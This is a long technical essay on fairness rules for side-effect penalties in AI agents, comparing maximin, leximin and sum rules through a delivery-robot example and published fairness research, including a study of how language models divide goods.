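Software that enforces equality between groups already levels down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it flags a smaller share of those who will fall ill. A developer can raise recall for Black patients by relabeling those whose predictions are least certain from low risk to high risk. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and at some point the developer cannot accept any more. If a difference in recall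 remains, the developer can still remove it by relabeling white patients from high risk to low risk.

The table adds made-up numbers, with 100 future cancer patients in each group.

| Stage | Black patients flagged | White patients flagged | Gap | Most cancers missed in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| After relabeling Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
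| After relabeling white patients too | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The second change results in ten more missed cancers and no additional ones caught, yet a gap penalty rewards it. A maximin penalty rewards the first change, because it reduces the largest number missed from 40 to 30, but neither rewards nor penalizes the second.

Developers seldom set out to lower a group's recall. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that recall can be equal at any level, since a system that flags everyone and a system that flags no one both achieve it. Developers therefore usually look for the most accurate system that has equal recall. Relabeling uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases, so the most accurate way to close the gap is to raise recall for one group and lower it for the other.

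Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern in two widely used toolkits. They ran FairLearn's introductory example on a standard income dataset, using deeper decision trees than the original. They enforced three kinds of equality in turn, and each time the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. The other toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360, produced a similar result on credit data. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not by themselves prove leveling down, because the advantaged group's loss might have been necessary for the other group's gain. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides the fact that someone has lost.

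Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a finding by Zietlow and colleagues that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall between groups while lowering average recall for every group. A method that does this violates even the weak Pareto principle.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as a remedy. The developer requires each group's recall or share of positive decisions to reach a set minimum, instead of requiring equal rates. Lowering a group's rate never helps meet the minimum. When they raised the minimum share of positive decisions on the income data, the women's share rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together.

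The best evidence that the men's losses were needless comes from a further comparison, in which Mittelstadt and colleagues gave women the same increased share of positive decisions as under enforced equality but left the men's decisions unchanged. The men lost neither positive decisions nor accuracy, and the system was more accurate overall than under enforced equality. Raising the women's share to the men's original level lowered accuracy more.

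For a side-effect penalty, the equivalent of a minimum rate is a cap on each bystander's loss. In the income example, the developers could still use accuracy to choose among the systems that met the minimum. The robot's designer needs a separate penalty on losses below the cap to choose among the options that meet it.

### When one group's loss pays for another's gain

A hospital with a fixed number of scans cannot keep relabeling patients as high risk. Suppose that in the cancer example it can follow up only 140 of the 200 future patients, leaving false alarms aside. The original system uses all 140 places, 60 for Black patients and 80 for white patients. Flagging 70 Black patients and 80 white patients would take 150 places, more than the hospital has. If it flags 70 in each group, ten places move from white patients to Black patients. The result is the same as in the last row of the table,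 but it is no longer leveling down, because the ten places help someone.

*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leveling down from minimax fairness, the machine-learning counterpart of a maximin penalty. In its account, minimax fairness increases the harm to other groups only when necessary. If resources are limited, some groups may have to receive less so that others can receive more, whereas leaving resources unused counts as leveling down.

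They also prove that, with a fixed number of positive decisions, minimizing the largest harm makes all groups' harms equal. If any places were left over, the hospital could reduce the largest harm by giving them to the worst-off groups. If one group suffered less harm than the others, the hospital could reduce the largest harm by moving some of that group's places to the others.

The proof assumes that a group's harm always falls when it receives more places. This assumption fails in the street example, since A waits ten minutes no matter how much the neighbors put up with. Minimizing the largest loss then does not guarantee that the robot harms others only when necessary, and B can lose ten minutes for nobody's benefit. Before relying on the claim about minimax fairness, a designer should check whether the worst-off person can be helped.

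### Throwing a good away to avoid envy

People sometimes level down on purpose. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares the choices of four language models with those of human participants in a 2007 experiment by Herreiner and Puppe. Each of ten problems asked for the fairest way to divide several goods, and sometimes money, between two or three people. The instructions stated how much each person valued each good and allowed the decider to throw goods away. Hosseini and Khanna gave each model every problem 100 times.

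In the simplest problem, two people each value one good at nearly 50, and a third good is worth 5 to either of them. If the decider throws the third good away, the two people receive 49 and 48, and neither would rather have the other's share. If the second person gets it, they receive 49 and 53, and the first person envies the second, whose share is worth 51 to the first. Of the human participants, 70.4 percent threw the good away and 23.2 percent gave it to the second person. Under maximin, giving the good to the second person is better, because the smaller value rises from 48 to 49.

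A problem with three people and four goods more closely resembles the choice between Routes 1 and 3. The fourth good is worth 7 to everyone.

| Who gets the fourth good | Values received | Smallest value | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32, 33, 32 | 32 | 64.4% |
| Nobody | 31, 31, 31 | 31 | 16.5% |
| One of the three | 39, 33, 32, or 32, 40, 32, or 32, 33, 39 | 32 | 10.2% |

Maximin ranks the first and last rows equally, and most participants broke the tie by leveling down. Those who chose the second row leveled down further, since all three people receive less than in the first. A gap penalty would select the second row, but maximin rules it out.

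Participants were asked which division was fairest, not which was best, and the item being divided was worth little. A participant could agree with Temkin that throwing it away was fairer and still think it a waste. So although many people apparently see something good in leveling down, these choices may be weaker evidence against Parfit than they seem.

The four models, all from 2024, also threw away the least valuable good in both problems, and Hosseini and Khanna conclude that they did so to avoid envy. In another test, which casts doubt on this explanation, Hosseini and Khanna changed the values in the three-person problem so that the decider could give the fourth good to the worst-off person without making anyone envious. Throwing it away left the three people with 65, 55 and 45, while giving it to that person left them with 65, 55 and 55.

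| Model | Threw the good away | Gave it to the worst-off person | Any other division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 53 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28 | 1 | 71 |

Claude and Gemini usually discarded a good that would have helped the worst-off person without making anyone envious. Hosseini and Khanna give a simpler reason for Claude's behavior, which is that it tended to give each person their favorite good and discard the rest. That looks more like a shortcut than a commitment to fairness. Several models also discarded the spare good significantly more often in the original problems when they had to answer in a fixed format from the start.

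Other results suggest that language models have no general preference for equality. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah) found that several models told to be fair tended to favor collective welfare over equal shares. An agent built on a language model may therefore level down in one situation and maximize total welfare in another, so a designer cannot rely on it to break a maximin tie in favor of bystanders.

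Envy can also enter a maximin penalty through the bystanders' value functions. Suppose A minds a ten-minute wait more when nobody else has to wait, so that A's loss is 12 if A waits alone and 10 if everyone waits. Delaying the whole street now helps A, so it no longer counts as leveling down. The largest loss falls from 12 to 10, which gives a maximin robot a positive reason to make the other four wait. A designer can prevent this by leaving feelings about other people's losses out of the value functions.

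### Searching for a harmless alternative

A designer can test for leveling down directly by searching for another policy that earns the same task reward, leaves nobody worse off and leaves somebody better off. If the current policy causes losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the search is for a policy with losses ℓ′₁, …, ℓ′ₙ that solves this problem:

minimize Σ ℓ′ᵢ, subject to ℓ′ᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ for every bystander i, and new task reward ≥ old task reward − ε

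The tolerance ε is a small amount of task reward the designer is willing to give up. The needless loss is the difference between the old and new totals. The search gives these results for the three original routes, which earn equal task reward.

| Route in use | Better route for somebody and worse for nobody | Needless delay |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | None | 0 minutes |
| Route 2 | None | 0 minutes |
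| Route 3 | Route 1 | 32 minutes |

Route 2 passes the test because switching to Route 1 would delay A by a minute. The test detects only waste, so it will not flag a robot that makes many people wait to save one person very little time.

Even a small tolerance can change the result. If Route 3 earns 20.1 and Route 1 earns 20, a search with ε set to zero does not flag Route 3, but a tolerance of 0.1 is enough to flag it. The designer should choose ε before seeing the results, since it sets how much reward to give up to spare bystanders.

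With a short list of routes, the designer can compare every pair. For a trained agent, the designer can search by training a second policy that starts as a copy of the first, with a reward for reducing the total loss and a heavy penalty for breaking any of the constraints. Both policies should run through the same simulated days so that neither gets an advantage by chance. The designer should also compare the bystanders' values before the cutoff at zero, to find missed gains as well as needless losses.

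The search can raise a false alarm if it compares expected losses. Tossing a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben loses 10 units gives each an expected loss of 5, which looks better for both than each losing 6 for certain. A designer who cares about actual outcomes should rule out such policies by requiring that nobody does worse on any simulated day.

If the search finds a better policy, that policy proves the agent was leveling down. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the second policy may have failed to learn. Repeating the search from several random starts makes a negative result more credible, as does planting a known case of waste, such as Route 3, to check that the search can find it.

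## What leximin tie-breaking repairs and what it leaves

Searching for a harmless alternative finds leveling down only after an agent has learned to do it. An agent that ranks its options by leximin prefers Route 1 to Route 3 from the start, because the comparison continues when the largest losses are equal. It works as follows:

1. Sort each loss vector from the largest loss to the smallest.
2. Go down the two sorted lists together to the first place where they differ.
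3. Prefer the option with the smaller loss at that place. If the lists never differ, the options tie.

Route 2's sorted list starts with 9 and the other two start with 10, so Route 2 comes first. Routes 1 and 3 tie at 10, but their second entries are 0 and 8, so Route 1 beats Route 3.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Route 1 | Route 3 | Route 2 |
| Maximin | Route 2 | Routes 1 and 3 (tied) | |
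| Leximin | Route 2 | Route 1 | Route 3 |

Leximin agrees with maximin whenever maximin has a preference, and differs only by breaking ties.

Because leximin sorts the harms, it compares positions in the list rather than particular people. Suppose one route delays A by 10 minutes and B by 3, and another delays A by 2 and B by 10. The sorted lists are (10, 3) and (10, 2), so leximin selects the second route, even though B's delay rises from 3 minutes to 10.

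### From Sen's book to Rawls's footnote

Amartya Sen proposed the rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). According to Gilardone's *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (2011), Sen taught a course on social justice at Harvard in 1968 with Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Sen and Rawls were both writing their books at the time, and each read the other's manuscript.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of the 1971 book, calls his version the "lexical difference principle" and refers to Sen's book in a footnote. The principle makes the same comparison between the welfare levels of a society's representative persons. Sen introduced the shorter name "leximin" in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), "for brevity, and not out of disrespect".

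Rawls doubted that anyone would need the tie-breaking. He thought that if a change greatly benefited the better-off, a society could surely find some way to improve the worst-off's position as well, so he kept to the simpler principle. That may be true of a society with taxes and schools, but a delivery robot cannot transfer the minutes it saves B, C, D and E to A.

Leximin may not be what Rawls had in mind. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that he gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst-off. Leximin applied to individual bystanders is therefore closer to Sen's formal version than to Rawls's own principle.

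### Four conditions that only leximin meets

The economist Peter Hammond published the standard argument for leximin in 1976. It shows that anyone who accepts a few conditions on a ranking must accept leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state a version with four conditions, which read as follows for losses:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which loss.
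- Strong Pareto: if nobody loses more and somebody loses less, the option is better.
- Hammond equity: suppose two options differ only for two people, and one of them has the larger loss under both. The option that is better for that person is then at least as good, however much the other person loses by it.
- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's losses under those two options.

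d'Aspremont and Gevers use a slightly stronger equity condition, with "better" in place of "at least as good". The theorem also assumes that the ranking covers every pair of options and is transitive, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

| Rule | Anonymity | Strong Pareto | Hammond equity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
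| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest avoidable loss | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third rule fails independence because adding or removing a route can change how much of a loss was avoidable. The other three rules satisfy independence only while the baseline stays fixed. If the designer changes the baseline, every loss can change, and so can the ranking of two unchanged routes.

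### How Hammond equity forces absolute priority

Most of these conditions are hard to object to, and the sum rule meets three of them. Hammond equity does the damage. Suppose only A and B live on the street, so that Route 1 causes losses of (10, 0) and Route 2 causes losses of (9, 9). Hammond equity does not apply directly, because A's loss on Route 2 is no larger than B's. Sen's proof for two people gets around this with a third option, which could here be (9.6, 9.3):

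1. A has the larger loss under both (10, 0) and (9.6, 9.3). Hammond equity therefore makes (9.6, 9.3) at least as good, even though A saves 0.4 minutes and B loses 9.3.
2. Both residents lose less under (9, 9) than under (9.6, 9.3), so strong Pareto makes (9, 9) better.
3. By transitivity, (9, 9) is better than (10, 0). By independence, this is true even if the third option is not available.

The argument works for any reduction in the largest loss, however small, because there is always a possible third option in between. If A and B change places as the worst-off person, anonymity lets us swap their names first. The largest loss therefore has absolute priority over the other one.

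With more residents, we can repeat the first step for each neighbor, changing the table from Route 1 to Route 2 through exchanges between A and one other person at a time.

| Stage | Delays of A to E (minutes) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | |
| 1 | (9.8, 9.7, 0, 0, 0) | A saves 0.2, B loses 9.7 |
| 2 | (9.6, 9.7, 9.5, 0, 0) | A saves 0.2, C loses 9.5 |
| 3 | (9.4, 9.7, 9.5, 9.3, 0) | A saves 0.2, D loses 9.3 |
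| 4 | (9.2, 9.7, 9.5, 9.3, 9.1) | A saves 0.2, E loses 9.1 |
| Route 2 | (9, 9, 9, 9, 9) | Everyone saves time |

Hammond equity supports each of the first four changes and strong Pareto supports the last, so Route 2 is better than Route 1. The same argument works for a street with a thousand residents, but with smaller steps. More generally, Hammond (1979) shows in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that if a rule satisfies independence, applies to all possible welfare levels and resolves every conflict between two people by leximin, then it resolves all conflicts that way.

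Sen finds the move from two people to many the least acceptable part of leximin. With only two people, and no way to measure how much each would gain or lose, he thinks it may be reasonable to side with the worse-off. He doubts that it makes sense to side with the worst-off person in a community of a billion people when everyone else's interests conflict with that person's.

Sen traces the problem to the seemingly harmless assumption that people whose welfare is the same under both options should not influence the choice. Under this assumption, the exchange between A and E in the table is as acceptable as the one between A and B, even though three neighbors have already given up more than nine minutes each. The sum rule also satisfies this assumption but doesn't produce the problem, so the problem must come from combining the assumption with Hammond equity. Someone who rejects Route 2 can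 refuse the first exchange, since saving 0.2 minutes seems a poor reason to make anybody wait 9.7.

### When nobody can measure the size of a loss

Hammond equity is easier to defend if we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, because no one can then object that A saves too little and B loses too much. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider rules for that situation that meet the other three conditions, use only the order of people's welfare levels and ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect. They prove that when two people are in conflict and one is worse off under both options, such a rule must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person. The first kind of rule is leximin, and the second is leximax, which gives priority to whoever is best off.

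A compromise between A's interests and the neighbors' therefore has to take the sizes of their losses into account. A designer who penalizes side effects already has these sizes, because calculating a loss means subtracting one value from another, so the designer cannot cite a lack of information as a reason to ignore them.

The sizes of the losses may still be unreliable. For instance, nobody may know whether a ten-minute wait is twice or five times as bad as a five-minute wait. Leximin gives the same ranking in both cases, provided that longer waits are always worse and the scale is the same for everyone. The sum rule can give different rankings. It ranks waits of (10, 0) and (5, 5) minutes equally if a ten-minute wait is twice as bad, but ranks (5, 5) as better if it is five times as bad.

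### What changes in the agent's choices

The next table applies both rules to the earlier examples of maximin's faults. It ranks only the losses and ignores the task reward.

| Problem | Options | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveling down | (10, 0) or (10, 10) | Tie | (10, 0) |
| One person's loss is unavoidable | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (10, 8, 8, 8, 8) | Tie | The first |
| More people suffer the same loss | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | Tie | The first |
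| Many lose so that one can gain slightly | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (9, 9, 9, 9, 9) | The second | The second |
| The largest losses are almost equal | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (9.99, 8, 8, 8, 8) | The second | The second |

Leximin always rejects leveling down, whereas maximin can be indifferent to it and so fails strong Pareto. If one person's loss rises and nobody's falls, at least one entry in the sorted list of losses becomes larger and none becomes smaller. The first entry that differs is therefore always larger after the change, so leximin rejects it.

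The repair for unavoidable losses is also more general than the table suggests. If a bystander loses the same amount under every option, leximin ranks the options as if that person were not there, even if that loss is not the largest. Subtracting unavoidable losses from the vector was meant to do the same, but unlike leximin, it required the designer to estimate those losses and decide which options counted as available.

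Leximin also leaves fewer ties to be broken by chance. Maximin ranked all 16 combinations of delaying or sparing A's four neighbors equally, but leximin ranks first only the one that spares all four.

These points apply to leximin as a pure ordering. An ordering does not specify how much task reward the agent should give up for a better loss vector, and turning it into a numerical penalty creates further problems.

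### A smaller repair

A designer who only wants to prevent leveling down could keep maximin but have the robot first discard every option that wastes someone's time for nobody's benefit. This removes Route 3.

*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) compares plain maximin, this smaller repair and leximin in economic models of uncertainty. In one model, a seller does not know what type of buyer will turn up and wants the highest guaranteed profit. The possible buyers play the same role as the residents on the street, since the seller's profit varies by buyer type and maximin counts only the lowest profit.

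Plain maximin can leave the seller with many tied choices, including wasteful ones. Discarding the wasteful choices helps, but with more than two types of buyer, some of the remaining choices are still very inefficient. Leximin leaves exactly one choice, which is efficient. In the street example, suppose A must wait ten minutes either way, and the options are to delay B by eight minutes or to delay C, D and E by one minute each. Discarding wasteful choices leaves both options, because each is better for somebody. Leximin picks the second because its second-largest loss is one minute instead of eight.

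Even when leximin leaves only one choice, that choice can be a bad one. In another of Kambhampati's models, a firm decides whether to produce a public good, which benefits everyone in a group. Leximin again leaves one choice, but in a large group the firm has an appreciable chance of producing the good only when nearly everyone values it highly. The group therefore goes without the good in many cases where the good's total value exceeds the cost of producing it.

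### Many people still lose for one

The fourth row of the table shows the main fault that leximin doesn't fix. Like maximin, it takes Route 2 no matter how many residents the street has.

Leximin fails a very weak condition that Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne call minimal aggregation in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. It requires that a small enough loss to one person can be worth accepting for large enough gains to everyone else. Suppose the robot takes Route 2 and could spare B, C, D and E their nine minutes by making A wait 9.01 minutes instead of 9. Leximin rejects the change because A would lose another 0.6 seconds. Utilitarianism satisfies the condition, and so does the priority view if the extra weight it gives the worse-off is finite.

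### A difference of 0.6 seconds

The last row of the table shows that a tiny difference between the largest losses can undo the repairs. If Route 3 delays A by 9.99 minutes instead of 10, those losses no longer tie, and leximin ignores the rest of the list. The four neighbors again wait eight minutes each, this time to save A 0.6 seconds.

Exact ties, though common in made-up examples, are rare in measurements. Suppose A would wait ten minutes on either route, but the robot estimates the delay separately for each, with small random errors. The estimate for Route 3 will be lower about half the time, and the robot will then choose Route 3. It does no better than a maximin robot that tosses a coin. Better data does not help, because smaller errors still leave one estimate slightly below the other.

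A tie remains if the robot uses one estimate of A's delay for both routes, but the designer would have to know beforehand that the route does not affect A. Ties also occur when losses come in whole units, such as the number of buses a resident misses. A designer who expects leximin to protect the other residents should therefore count how often the largest losses in the logs are exactly equal. If they almost never are, the agent is following maximin in practice.

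### Treating near-equal losses as tied

The obvious fix is a tolerance like the one suggested for ten minutes against nine, within which two losses count as tied. With a tolerance of 1 minute, 10.00 and 9.99 tie, and the robot goes on to the second-largest losses. But 10 and 9.2 also tie, 9.2 and 8.4 tie, and 10 and 8.4 do not. The ranking can then go in a circle:

| Option | Largest loss | Second-largest loss | Beats | Reason |
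|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | Y | 10 and 9.2 tie, and 0 is less than 3 |
| Y | 9.2 | 3 | Z | 9.2 and 8.4 tie, and 3 is less than 6 |
| Z | 8.4 | 6 | X | 8.4 is less than 10 by more than 1 |

Fleurbaey and colleagues call the condition that rules out such circles acyclicity, and consider it about as uncontroversial as any consistency requirement. A robot that violates it has no best option. If it compares the options one at a time and keeps the winner, its final choice depends on which two it compares first. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. A robot that reconsiders its route on the way could switch from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X, using up battery each time.

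The robot can avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the best available option. Z's largest loss, 8.4 minutes, is the lowest, so the robot keeps every option whose largest loss is within 1 minute of that. This leaves Y and Z, and the robot chooses Y because its second loss is smaller. But if Z becomes unavailable, the lowest largest loss is Y's, at 9.2 minutes. The robot then keeps both X and Y, and chooses X because its second loss is smaller. Removing an option that the robot was not going to choose has changed its choice from Y to X, so the procedure violates independence, as subtracting unavoidable losses did.

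Computer scientists use another kind of approximation when an exact leximin solution is too hard to compute. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies how to share a limited electricity supply among households. It defines an allocation as good enough if leximin ranks it at least as high as every alternative once the alternative's values are multiplied by a factor such as 0.9. This works as a target for an algorithm, but it does not prevent waste. Suppose two households could receive (12, 12), (11, 24) or (11, 11) hours of power a day. With a factor of 0.9, (12, 12) becomes (10.8, 10.8), so both of the other allocations are good enough. But (11, 11) gives the second household 13 fewer hours than (11, 24) and gives the first household no more. A designer who uses an approximate leximin solver should therefore check its solutions for leveling down.

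Rounding every loss before the comparison is safer. Rounded losses are ordinary numbers, so the ranking cannot be circular, and other options do not affect how two options compare. If two rounded lists are identical, the robot can choose the option with the smaller total of the original losses, which preserves strong Pareto. Rounded to the nearest five minutes, the losses on the three routes become (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 10, 10, 10). Route 1 comes first, and Route 3 beats Route 2 because its original total is smaller, just as under the sum rule.

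But small differences still matter at the edge of a band. A delay of 7.6 minutes rounds to 10 and a delay of 7.4 rounds to 5, so the robot would make all five residents wait 7.4 minutes to keep A from waiting 7.6. The designer can make this less arbitrary by placing the edges where the harm really changes, for example at the delay that makes a resident miss a train.

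## Training an agent with a leximin penalty

Rounding the losses also removes an obstacle to training. A reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a single number, but when losses vary continuously, no single number can represent the leximin ranking for two or more people. The designer therefore has no exact leximin penalty to multiply by λ and subtract from the task reward. Rounded losses make such a penalty possible, but it protects bystanders less than one would expect from the ranking.

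### Why no formula represents leximin

Suppose a function f gave every pair of delays a penalty, and the penalty was lower whenever leximin ranked the pair higher. The following argument shows that f cannot exist:

1. For any delay x between 5 and 10 minutes, leximin ranks (x, 0) above (x, 1). The penalty f(x, 1) is therefore higher than f(x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
2. If y is even slightly longer than x, leximin ranks (x, 1) above (y, 0). The whole gap for x therefore lies below the gap for y, so no two gaps overlap.
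3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the gaps don't overlap, each delay has a fraction of its own.
4. There are not enough fractions. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a numbered list, but no numbered list contains every delay between 5 and 10.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the problem to one assumption of expected utility theory, continuity. A single number can represent preferences between lotteries only if those preferences are continuous, which requires that, for any three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are losses of (9, 0), (9, 1) and (10, 0), and lotteries are compared first by their expected largest loss. Any chance of (10, 0), however small, makes a lottery between (9, 0) and (10, 0) worse than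 (9, 1). With no chance of (10, 0), the lottery is better than (9, 1), so no lottery between the two is exactly as good.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of numbers compared in order can represent preferences that lack continuity. An agent can therefore follow leximin if its training method can work with such a list.

### Minimizing one loss at a time

Staged optimization does this by solving a series of ordinary problems. The designer first finds the smallest achievable value of the largest loss. With that value as a limit, the designer minimizes the total of the two largest losses, then the total of the three largest, and so on. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, use this procedure for benefits, with one round per person. If only Routes 1 and 3 are open, it needs just two rounds:

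| Round | Quantity to minimize | Route 1 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest loss | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Total of the two largest losses | 10 | 18 |

Once the largest loss is at its minimum, minimizing the sum of the two largest losses is equivalent to minimizing the second-largest, and the sum is easier for standard solvers to handle. If A has the largest loss in round 1, it would be a mistake to fix A's loss and move on to the other residents, because another option may have the same largest loss but leave a different resident worst off.

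*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for several reward signals in a fixed order of priority. One kind estimates each action's value separately for each signal. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value on the first signal is within a small tolerance of the best, then narrows these down by the second signal, and so on. Another kind adjusts the policy directly, improving the first signal quickly and the later ones more slowly, while preventing the earlier ones from falling by more than a tolerance.

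The fixed order is a problem if each signal belongs to one resident. With A's delay first and B's second, the robot would protect A even when B was much worse off. The designer can avoid this by recording each resident's total delay, sorting the totals when the robot finishes, and using the largest as the first signal, the second-largest as the second, and so on. Each signal can then represent a different resident from one run to the next. The agent compares the expected largest delay first, then the expected second-largest.

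Skalse and colleagues prove that the action-value algorithms converge to an optimal policy under certain conditions, two of which are demanding. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. Designers generally cannot know that difference in advance. Read literally, the second condition also fails whenever two actions tie exactly, which is when leximin is supposed to help. Presumably the proof only needs unequal values to differ by more than the tolerance.

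For other tolerances, Skalse and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the first two signals fall short of their optimal values by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 minutes allows a shortfall of 10 discounted minutes, as large as A's whole delay. The guarantee covers only the first two signals, so on a street with five residents it leaves out three of the losses.

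### Where the task goes

The robot must also account for the task reward, so it applies leximin only to options that earn at least the required reward. The table adds the option of staying at the depot, which earns nothing and delays nobody. Routes 1, 2 and 3 earn 20, 17 and 20.1.

| Required task reward | Options that qualify | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | Route 3 | Route 3 |
| 20 | Routes 1 and 3 | Route 1 |
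| 17 | Routes 1, 2 and 3 | Route 2 |
| 0 | All three routes and the depot | Depot |

The first row amounts to putting the task first, so bystanders' losses only break ties between equally rewarding options. The last row puts the task last, and the robot never delivers anything if every route delays someone. A required minimum between these extremes can work, but the robot will give up all the reward above it for tiny reductions in bystanders' losses. In the third row, it gives up 3 units of reward to save A one minute by taking Route 2.

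A minimum reward also doesn't limit how bad the harm can be. If the designer requires a reward of 20, the robot will deliver the parcel even when the least harmful route delays everyone by three hours. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) includes an approach in which the agent stops working if it cannot avoid side effects. Such an agent would never start on this street, because A always has to wait. It seems better to combine the minimum with a cap on the largest loss, and to keep the robot at its depot if every route would exceed the cap.

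Researchers have built agents that put their task first and reducing side effects second. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* describes an agent that may fall short of the best possible task reward by up to a set amount to reduce a penalty for side effects. The agent learns this penalty from human feedback or its own exploration. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues extended the idea to several agents whose actions jointly cause side effects. In two simulated domains, their agents reduced side effects more than agents that did not coordinate. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) also ranks the agents' tasks above reducing side effects.

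All three treat reducing side effects as a single objective, so they never compare one bystander's loss with another's. Nobody appears to have published a side-effect agent trained with leximin over bystanders' losses, so evidence on how well such training works has to come from related problems.

Required minimums can cause problems in training. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few existing methods for problems of this kind were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some agents failed to reach their goal. The Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning usually uses to compute a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, does not apply here. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and an alternative method that adjusts the policy directly.

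### Steep weights on the sorted losses

If losses come in whole minutes from 0 to 10, a single number can represent leximin. For five people, the designer sorts the losses from largest to smallest, multiplies them by 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1, and adds the results. Each weight is eleven times the next, so the total is a five-digit number in base 11 whose digits are the sorted losses. One more minute on the largest loss outweighs any possible decrease in the losses after it, just as 500 is more than 499.

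| Route | Weighted total | Divided by 14,641 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 2 | 144,945 | 9.90 |
| Route 1 | 146,410 | 10.00 |
| Route 3 | 158,122 | 10.80 |

The ranking is exactly the same as leximin's. Dividing by 14,641 makes one minute on the largest loss add 1 to the penalty, so λ keeps its usual meaning. A minute then adds only 0.09 if it falls on the second-largest loss, 0.008 on the third and 0.00007 on the fifth.

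A small reward can therefore outweigh the ranking. Route 3 makes B, C, D and E wait a total of 32 minutes more than Route 1, but with λ = 1 this adds only 0.80 to the penalty. If Route 3 earns a bonus of 0.9, the robot takes it. The designer can raise λ, but at λ = 2 the penalty for A's ten minutes cancels the whole reward of 20 for delivering by Route 1, and a bonus of 1.7 would still make the robot prefer Route 3.

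As under maximin, the agent can also still gain by harming many people. In the example where harming each person earns the agent a reward of 3 and causes that person a loss of 5, harming two people brings a penalty of 5.45 and a reward of 6, while harming five brings a penalty of 5.50 and a reward of 15. With this weighting, the penalty never exceeds 5.50, however many people the agent harms.

These penalties depend on the spacing of the scores, which leximin does not specify. For example, the designer could number all 3,003 possible sorted lists from best to worst and use the numbers as penalties. If the designer scaled them so that Route 1's penalty was again 10, Route 3's would be 12.47 instead of 10.80. The ranking is the same, but the neighbors' delays add about three times as much to the penalty.

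Different spacing cannot solve the problem of bulk harm, however. Suppose seven people live on the street, and the penalty is any number that respects leximin:

1. To deter the agent from harming all seven for a reward of 21, the penalty for seven losses of 5 must be at least 21.
2. Leximin ranks a single loss of 10 below seven losses of 5, so the penalty for a single loss of 10 must be higher still.
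3. The robot then refuses to deliver by Route 1, which earns 20 and delays only A.

No combination of spacing and λ both deters the bulk harm and permits the delivery. The sum rule can do both, since at λ = 1 its penalty is 35 for the seven losses and 10 for the single loss. A designer who wants both a leximin ranking and a single penalized reward must leave the bulk harm undeterred, block the delivery, or keep the numbers small.

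The weights and the ranking can also disagree when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that under one option A loses 10 minutes with 50 percent probability and 9 otherwise, while nobody else loses anything. Under a second option, the probability falls to 49 percent, but the four neighbors always lose 8 minutes each. An agent that compares expected losses in stages picks the second option, because the expected largest loss is 9.49 instead of 9.50. With steep weights, the expected penalties are 9.50 and 10.29, so the agent picks the first option, which is an improvement on the leximin choice.

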